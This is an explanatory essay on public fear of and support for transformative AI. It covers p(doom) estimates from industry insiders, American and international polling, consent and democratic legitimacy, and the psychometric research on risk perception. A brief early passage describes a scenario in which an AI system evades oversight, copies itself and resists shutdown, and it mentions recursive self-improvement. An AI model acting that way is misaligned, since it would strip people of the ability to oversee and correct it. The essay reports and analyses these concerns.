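# Public fear of transformative AI, public welcome for it, and the question of consent

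## What do transformative AI, catastrophic risk and consent mean here?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most people who answer surveys about advanced AI say they fear it could threaten human survival. Yet most polls find more support for slowing AI down than for ending it, and many of those who are afraid also expect to benefit. This raises the psychological question of how fear and welcome go together, and the moral question of whether anyone may expose the public to a risk of catastrophe without its consent.

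### Transformative AI and superintelligence

The comparison with the two revolutions comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He chose those two because he thought each had permanently changed civilisation. The agricultural revolution happened within roughly the last 10,000 years and the industrial revolution within the last 300, and he thought it a mistake to dismiss another such change as unprecedented.

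That definition leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one. An AI system could meet it in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives a transition of that size. It could do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, in 2016, for roughly what human workers cost. Or it could be something like a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon, advanced enough to drive the transition itself. He admitted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

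The definition focuses on what AI does to the world, so a system could qualify without consciousness, emotions or many ordinary human abilities. It is also neutral about whether the change would be good, so a person who longs for transformative AI and a person who dreads it can have the same event in mind, or quite different ones. Three years later Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and he did not blame them (Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*). Polls can have a similar problem, since a respondent who hears "advanced AI" may be picturing a somewhat better chatbot.

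Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's slightly stricter definition, which Karnofsky quotes, requires it to think far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". A superintelligence would very probably be transformative, but transformative AI need not be superintelligent. Karnofsky's example is a system that speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, but remains poor at much else. A person could therefore, without contradiction, want transformative AI in medicine and want nobody to build superintelligence.

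### Catastrophe, extinction and p(doom)

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a vast scale. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second could happen if people survived but could never take back control of the world from machines.

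Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad paths to such outcomes. In the first, people use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. In the second, humans lose control of an AI system that evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors faster than people can understand or check the results.

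People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" as shorthand for their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they disagree on what counts as doom. Some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines it as the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, which is the most useful definition because its meaning is fixed.

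Guesses at the probability of doom from AI vary widely. According to Axios, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who now runs AMI Labs, thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in founding modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) argues that such a figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim, but has no data behind it.

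She is right that there are no past AI takeovers to count, so p(doom) is a poor measurement, though it can still be an honest report of what a well-placed person believes. Two such reports are comparable only if they concern the same event and deadline and make the same assumptions about how carefully developers behave, which is rare.

### Estimate, fear, preference and consent

People often mix up four things when they talk about public attitudes to AI, and a headline about "worried" citizens can refer to almost any of them.

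A probability estimate is a belief that can be right or wrong, and a person can hold a high one calmly. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, has put his p(doom) as high as 20%. In July 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that even if it did not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Fear is a feeling, and people can have it without estimating a probability. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, about half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Those answers show how people feel, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is or what they want anyone to do.

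A policy preference is a wish about what governments or companies should do. It depends partly on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is, but also on the benefits they hope for and on what rivals might do in the meantime. Field's survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, shows how loosely beliefs about risk and policy preferences are connected. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Field also asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that beats the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Safety researchers were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated, yet most of them chose "eventually, but not soon" over "never". These results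 illustrate the point but do not measure the profession's views, because only ten or so safety researchers took part and about nine in ten of those invited did not reply.

Consent is different because a person gives it to someone, which changes what the recipient may do. A patient who agrees to an operation makes permissible what would otherwise be an assault. Philosophers dispute whether silence, or the agreement a person would have given if asked, can ever make an act permissible in the same way. But surveying a patient's general opinion of surgery does not give the surgeon permission to operate.

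Suppose a schoolteacher thinks there is a one in ten chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime, and this frightens her. She still wants her government to let development continue, slowly and under inspection, because she hopes AI will help cure her son's illness. She has an estimate, a fear and a policy preference, but she hasn't consented to anything. Nobody asked for her consent, and nobody would have stopped if she had refused. A company would be wrong to cite her answer to a pollster as her agreement, because she was saying what she thinks the rules should be, not waiving any claim she has against the company.

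### What developers say about the odds

The question of consent is more pressing because some people inside the AI companies also warn of disaster. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, publicly backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that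 AI kills everyone "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the next day. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He called the numbers "subjective beliefs" and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable ones. His estimate had shifted by mid-November, when he told a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that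 he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that a week before the podcast he told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

These figures describe different things. Amodei's "really, really badly" has no deadline or definition. Hubinger means that everyone dies, while Christiano means a loss of control, after which, he wrote, "most people could die". Deadlines also change in retelling. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later gives the deadline for AI destroying humanity as 2030, about six years too early. Hubinger rated the risk from models that already existed as low, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026).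 His worry is about systems that companies have not yet built, so someone could still ask the public first.

Some observers doubt that the warnings are sincere. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested to the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as AI companies head for the stock market. This suspicion is reasonable but limited, because the most alarming statements came from people who said they spoke for themselves. They include Christiano and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, who was posting in a personal capacity according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's formal warning is weaker evidence of what the company believes. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, mentions "catastrophic or existential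 risks to humanity". Lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed.

An investor can read more than 90 pages of risk factors in the prospectus and then decide not to buy, but a farmer in Peru who will never own a share faces the same chance of extinction without being asked. Axios compares the insiders' odds to a head of safety at Boeing announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is too kind to the AI companies in one respect, because passengers can choose not to fly.

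Developers who believe their own estimates are therefore knowingly exposing billions of people to a danger that almost none of them have accepted. Whether this wrongs those people is a separate and difficult question. People impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, and nobody thinks a driver needs every pedestrian's consent.

### Legitimacy, and what facts can settle

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves to become more powerful (Booth 2025, *'Ultimate risk'*). Humanity has no procedure for making that decision, and in practice companies make it within whatever limits governments set. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow the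 race on their own and who urge governments and other outside institutions to impose restraint.

A decision has democratic legitimacy when the people bound by it had a fair say, either in making it or in choosing and controlling those who made it. Legitimacy is easier to get than consent. Someone who voted against the party that raised her taxes did not agree to pay more, but most people would still say that the government may collect the money. Similarly, the neighbours of a nuclear reactor are not each asked for consent, but a public authority licenses the plant, and voters can replace the politicians who oversee that authority. So building transformative AI might be legitimate without everyone's consent. It might also have neither legitimacy nor consent, and a vote in one country would give no say to people in other countries, who would share the danger.

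Some of the questions here are empirical. Evidence could in principle show how many people fear advanced AI, what they want done about it, why the same person can feel both fear and hope, and whether opinions survive a change in a question's wording. The probability of catastrophe is also an empirical question, although nobody has a reliable way to work it out. Other questions are moral, such as when one person may put another in danger for a benefit, and whether a majority may accept a risk of extinction on behalf of a minority that refuses it. A poll can show what people think about these moral questions, and their views deserve weight, but a majority can be mistaken about what it may do to other people.

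The question of whether the public has agreed to the building of transformative AI belongs to both groups. Answering it requires facts about what people said, did and had the chance to refuse, and a moral standard for what counts as agreement. Two people can accept every survey result and still disagree because only one of them thinks a general election is enough to count as agreement.

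## How many people fear advanced AI, and how many want it?

Most American adults are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and most want companies to build it more slowly. Only about one in ten feel mainly excited about its spread. Polls with different methods and questions have had similar results. There is less evidence from other countries, and most of it concerns AI in daily life rather than catastrophe.

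### Fear for human survival

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked a national sample of American adults: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The results came out on 30 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when insiders' warnings were getting heavy news coverage.

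Max Roser of the research site Our World in Data takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk of AI threatening humanity's survival (Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). His reading goes a little beyond the poll, because Quinnipiac's respondents reported a feeling and gave no odds. Another September poll came closer to asking for an estimate. About two-thirds of its respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*), although "moderate" might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another.

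Fear that AI will end humanity has also become partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov, which polls an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's poll for the Economist of 18–21 September found a similar gap on a broader question. In that poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

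Quinnipiac's survival question doesn't specify how AI would do the damage, so someone who imagines a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and someone who imagines a rebellious machine can both answer "very concerned". Asked in a second question which concerned them more, 52% of adults chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same order from a poll published on 18 September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would misuse them.

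Quinnipiac's 33% includes only those who fear autonomous AI more than misuse. Given the CBS result, many of the 52% who fear misuse more presumably fear autonomous AI too. Still, insiders such as Hubinger and Christiano warn mainly about losing control of AI systems, whereas the typical worried American thinks first about what other people will do with them.

### How fast people want AI to go

The most careful recent poll on the pace of AI development comes from the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC interviewed a probability sample of 2,140 adults, chosen at random, online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September 2026. The margin of sampling error was 2.9 points either way. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, 8% thought it was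 developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said "too fast".

People who think AI is moving too fast can still disagree about the remedy. Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do and offered four options. The largest group, 47%, wanted them to slow down, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and the remaining 23% gave other answers. The 30% must include people who would let work resume if the tests went well, so the share who want AI development to end for good is probably well below 30%.

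CBS also described its September findings as a wish to slow development but not stop it. Other polls with different wording also point towards caution. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* summarises an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026 in which 71% said AI was moving "too fast", 51% were pessimistic about AI and 25% were optimistic.

The usual argument against slowing down AI, that China would pull ahead, doesn't seem to persuade many people. President Trump has made this argument, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the NORC poll. A Fox News survey of registered voters in December 2025 included the argument in its question, and 8 in 10 still preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like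 China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). In the NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Support for rules is broader still. Quinnipiac found that 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, with 74% calling it very important and 17% somewhat important. Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" was supported by 86% and opposed by 9%. Slower development isn't a drawback for most of these respondents, since 77% of them wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway.

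A better way to measure support for regulation is to set it against something people might miss. When researchers at Rutgers University did this in August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026). So nine in ten Americans like the idea of guardrails, and about six in ten choose strict ones when they hear a reason for minimal regulation. Politicians would be wise to plan around the smaller majority.

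### Superintelligence itself

Few pollsters ask separately about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute did so in a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute is an advocacy organisation that works to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks, and it presented the results as a "clear mandate" for caution. However, it gave respondents short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and asked about benefits as well as dangers.

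*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64% of respondents either wanted companies to hold off building superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or wanted nobody ever to build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI if it were proven safe with people who would never accept it. For expert-level AI, the institute separated the two groups, and 40% wanted a halt until it is proven safe while 17% wanted it never to exist. This suggests that outright prohibition is a minority position, even in a survey by an organisation that would welcome it. The two groups may differ less in practice, because nobody knows whether such a system can be proven safe.

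In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both. Those positions are consistent only if people wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. Some may have just agreed with whichever cautious statement they were shown.

Respondents also doubted that they would get what they wanted. About half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, which is roughly the course that 5% wanted. 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, and the full report, Future of Life Institute (2025), found that a majority believed it would come whatever governments did.

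A year later the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. Bryson Gillette sells advice on public affairs, so it gains from showing that an issue affects how people vote.

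A poll that SSRS conducted for CNN in September 2026 gave an even more lopsided result, which makes it unlikely that these sponsors manufactured the opposition. However, CNN asked how people felt, while Bryson Gillette asked what should be allowed. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about the possibility that AI could surpass human intelligence, and three-quarters were more fearful than hopeful about AI's rapid growth in general. The prospect of superintelligence seems to frighten people more than AI as a whole does.

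### The overall balance of feeling

Roser's comparison, published in November 2026, is the best single check on whether Americans' negative views of AI come from the way pollsters ask. He compared five 2026 surveys, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, and left out polls from opt-in panels. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answer options.

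Pew, whose question is the longest-running, asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026). Gallup, which also offered a middle answer, found that 9% had a positive view. The Annenberg center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about AI's effect on the country over ten years, and 39% expected a negative effect, 18% expected a positive one and 35% expected the two to balance. Quinnipiac, which telephoned 1,397 adults in March, offered no middle answer. In its poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm.

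The share of enthusiasts is therefore 9% or 34%, depending on what one counts. Pew's 9% are the people who are more excited than concerned. The other 91% may include people who are very excited but equally concerned. Strong feelings are mostly negative, though. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Americans have become more wary of AI since Pew first asked in November 2021. Concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one then, and by more than five to one in June 2026. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but that seems unlikely to explain so large a change. Most of the shift happened early, and the concerned share has stayed near half since 2023. It rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, which could be due to chance.

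The alarm of September 2026 doesn't seem to have changed what people expect from AI in their own lives. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 53% expected harm from AI in their daily lives and 34% expected good, almost the same as in March. YouGov nevertheless reported that concern was rising quickly in September. Both findings could be right if people think of the AI they use separately from the AI they read about. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Many people may therefore have the tools on their phones in mind when they answer questions about AI in daily life.

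### What people hope for and what they expect to lose

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the clearest list of hopes and fears. The center asked a probability sample what kind of impact AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. It put some of the questions to 1,330 adults in February and March and the rest to 1,320 adults, mostly the same people, in June and July. Nine of the areas are below. The remaining respondents expected an equal mix or were not sure.

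| Area | Expect a positive impact | Expect a negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |
| Accuracy of online news | 12% | 51% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
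| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists, by more than three to one. Even people who had not used AI in the past month were slightly more hopeful than fearful about medicine. But 54% of these non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country and 9% a positive one, whereas heavy users split evenly at 29% each. Using AI may make people more positive about it, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

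Jobs are the most widely expected loss from AI. Semafor reported that in Gallup's May survey with Bentley University, nearly eight in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and 6% thought it would increase them. Fewer people worry about their own jobs: 29% of adults in the Annenberg survey worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Since 30% of the sample weren't working, that is about four in ten of those who were. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worries about his job, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

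Many people also think AI companies have both good and bad aims. In May, CBS and YouGov asked 2,064 adults which uses of AI they thought the companies were trying to encourage (CBS News, 2026). 71% said scientific and medical advances and 68% said making tasks easier, while 78% said replacing human workers and 78% said giving the companies more power. At least 49% must therefore have named both scientific and medical advances and replacing workers.

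The convenience of AI shows up more in people's behaviour than in their opinions. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025, and that one in five had used it for medical advice. Over the same year, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Use has grown alongside pessimism, so a person's use of a chatbot is poor evidence that she approves of it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. The share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

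Young Americans use AI more than any other age group but are the least optimistic about it. Among Annenberg's respondents under 30, 47% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country and 11% a positive one, compared with 30% and 21% of those over 65. In Gallup's survey, nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good.

### Trust in the people building it

Americans' doubts about AI extend to its makers. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. Trust in business generally is no better. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before, a drop that ended two years of slow improvement. In the Economist's February poll by YouGov (2026), 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI itself, and 35% had a fair amount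 or more.

People seem to want the government to do more to regulate AI, but they have little faith in it. In the NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it, more than trusted either one. Yet when Annenberg asked about regulation, 68% thought the government had done too little, including 58% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it had done too much. The Future of Life Institute's respondents put international scientific organisations first among those who should decide how advanced AI develops, with national regulators close behind and the companies fourth.

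### Other countries

The United States is one of the more worried countries in the world about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. Pew surveyed 5,023 Americans and interviewed 28,333 adults in the other countries by telephone, face to face or through a panel. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited.

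| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

Concern about AI was the most common answer in the United States, while mixed feelings were the most common in the typical country. Fewer than three in ten people were mainly excited in every country. Compared with the United States, other countries had more people with mixed feelings and only somewhat more who were mainly excited.

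Low concern can also reflect unfamiliarity with AI. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer to the question, and only 14% had heard or read a lot about AI. Unfamiliarity can't explain low concern in Japan, where 53% had heard a lot, more than in any other country surveyed, and where concern was still well below the American level. Trust in government may also play a part. In India, 89% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks, and people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Trust might produce enthusiasm, or general contentment might produce both.

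In 18 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, older adults leaned more towards concern than younger ones, the reverse of what Annenberg found when it asked Americans about the nation's future. Pew's survey didn't cover China, the other country where companies are building the most powerful models. It also had no question about extinction, so it gives no estimate of how many Indians or Germans share the fear that 73% of Americans reported to Quinnipiac.

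### The pattern to be explained

Large majorities of Americans want slower AI development and firmer rules, but only 30% chose even a temporary halt to powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Of the same respondents, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 43% of adults fear for humanity's survival to some degree and still did not choose a temporary halt. Enthusiasm for AI can't explain their choice, since only 9% of Americans are more excited than concerned about it, and medical research is the only area of life that most Americans expect it to improve.

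## Why are some risks dreaded more than others?

Cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. Psychologists began to explain such mismatches in the 1970s. Their main answer is that people respond to a hazard's character as well as its death toll, and fear hazards most when they seem catastrophic, fatal and beyond their control. The research began with a claim about choice, so it bears on consent as well as fear.

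### Starr's thousandfold gap

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from accident statistics how safe an activity needs to be. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, the number of people who die while skiing, flying or mining coal shows how much risk the public will accept for a given benefit. This method, called "revealed preferences", infers what people want from what they do.

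Starr's best-known conclusion was that, for the same benefit, the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary exposures, such as food preservatives. He also concluded that the acceptable risk of an activity rises with the cube of its benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity that was twice as beneficial.

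Starr's ratio of 1,000 rests on very little data. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted curves to his numbers and could not reproduce his cube law. They found that voluntary risks rose with roughly the 1.8th power of benefit. Starr had only four involuntary hazards (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards) and had assigned no benefit to the last. The curve for the other three rose with roughly the sixth power. The two curves crossed, so the gap between them was wide at some levels of benefit and zero at another. Otway and Cohen therefore thought any fixed ratio speculative, although they agreed that choice and personal control play an important part in whether people accept a risk. They added that Starr had hedged his results properly and that people who cited him often left the hedges out.

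### Asking people instead

A deeper problem with accident statistics is that they record the risks people ran, which may differ from the risks people thought they were running. If a miner doesn't know how often the roof collapses, his working there doesn't show how much danger he would accept. The statistics also don't distinguish people who were content with a risk from people who couldn't avoid it.

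Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted many of Starr's assumptions and asked people directly. Their 1978 paper *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* reported the judgments of 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. The method grew into the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for the few dimensions behind the ratings.

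The answers contradicted Starr's starting point, since society had apparently not reached a balance that these people thought optimal. In about half of all the judgments, people wanted the activity to be safer. In 40% they accepted its present risk, and in 10% they would have allowed more. The answers gave Starr some support on benefits, because people would accept more risk from activities they saw as more beneficial, but the correlation was modest, at 0.42 among people who had rated risks first and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits first.

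### How the ratings work

For *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber of Columbia University repeated the 1978 study as closely as they could. Participants considered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, skiing, vaccinations, handguns, surgery and nuclear power. The instructions described this as "a difficult, if not impossible, task" and compared it to voting on a law without having all the facts.

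Some participants judge only the risks and others only the benefits. Those judging risks order the 30 items by the danger of dying from them, give the least risky a score of 10, and score the others in proportion, so a 20 means twice as risky. They ignore benefits because the researchers want the gross risk, not the risk net of benefits. Those judging benefits score the items the same way, counting jobs, money, enjoyment and health and ignoring deaths.

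Everyone then says whether each activity is too risky, acceptable as it is, or could be riskier. Those who say "too risky" state how many times safer it would have to be, and that number is their risk adjustment factor. A person who would accept three times the present risk gets a factor of one-third, and a person who is satisfied gets a factor of 1. The researchers average the answers and calculate:

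acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ risk adjustment factor

Finally, everyone rates all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. The table lists the scales and the average ratings for nuclear power and X-rays in 2013.

| Question about the risk | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people take it on by choice? | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 |
| How soon does death or injury follow? | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 5.74 |
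| Do the people exposed know the risk? | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 3.89 |
| Does science know the risk? | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Can skill or care prevent death? | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Is the risk new? | new | old | 3.73 | 4.90 |
| Does it kill people singly or in large numbers? | chronic | catastrophic | 5.97 | 2.01 |
| Do people live with it calmly? | common | dread | 5.28 | 2.49 |
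| Are the consequences fatal when something goes wrong? | certainly not | certainly | 5.71 | 3.19 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, and participants thought scientists understood them about equally well. Their ratings differed most, by nearly four points, on whether each could kill many people at once. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) suggest in *Facts vs. Fears* that people associate nuclear reactors, but not hospital X-ray machines, with nuclear weapons.

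### From nine scales to two dimensions

After averaging the ratings, the researchers have a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each scale. Many of the columns rise and fall together. For instance, when people call a hazard voluntary, they also tend to call it controllable and well known.

Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying variables that could account for such overlaps. For example, a teacher who compared her pupils' marks in algebra, geometry, French and Spanish would probably find that pupils who did well in algebra also tended to do well in geometry, and that French and Spanish marks were similarly related. She could then describe each pupil with two numbers instead of four and lose little information. Factor analysis might similarly replace a hazard's nine ratings with scores on two factors.

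A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1. The average of a factor's nine squared loadings is the share of the variation in the ratings that the factor explains. In 1978 the larger factor explained 59% and the smaller one 21%, so two numbers per hazard kept about 80% of the variation in the original nine.

Researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load heavily on it, so the names are interpretations. Unknown risk is the factor for hazards that seem new, delayed and poorly understood, and dread risk is the factor for those that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at gut level. The 1978 data did not fit these labels neatly. The scale for gut-level dread loaded slightly more heavily on the unknown factor (0.67) than on the dread factor (0.60), and only the scale for fatal consequences clearly belonged to dread alone.

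### Nuclear power on the map

Hazards can be mapped by their scores on two factors, dread and unknown. The best-known map, in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), places 81 hazards this way, and earlier and later versions have much the same layout. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein give examples from the four corners in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Power mowers and bicycles score low on both factors. Microwave ovens and water chlorination seem unknown but not dreadful, while nerve gas and dams seem dreadful but well known. Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology score high on both.

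The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier lay people think it is, the more they want the risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they want. Slovic and colleagues found that the unknown score matters because people see an accident with a poorly understood technology as a warning of worse to come. They asked 78 students to rate how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as such a warning for each of 30 hazards. The ratings correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two combined.

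That may be why the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor had such large effects. It caused no immediate deaths, but stricter regulation and higher construction costs followed throughout the nuclear industry. In another small study, 21 women rated imaginary accidents. The number of deaths largely determined how much suffering they saw in an accident, but had little to do with how worried they would be or how much effort they thought prevention deserved. They were more worried by accidents that suggested a safety system had failed and could fail again.

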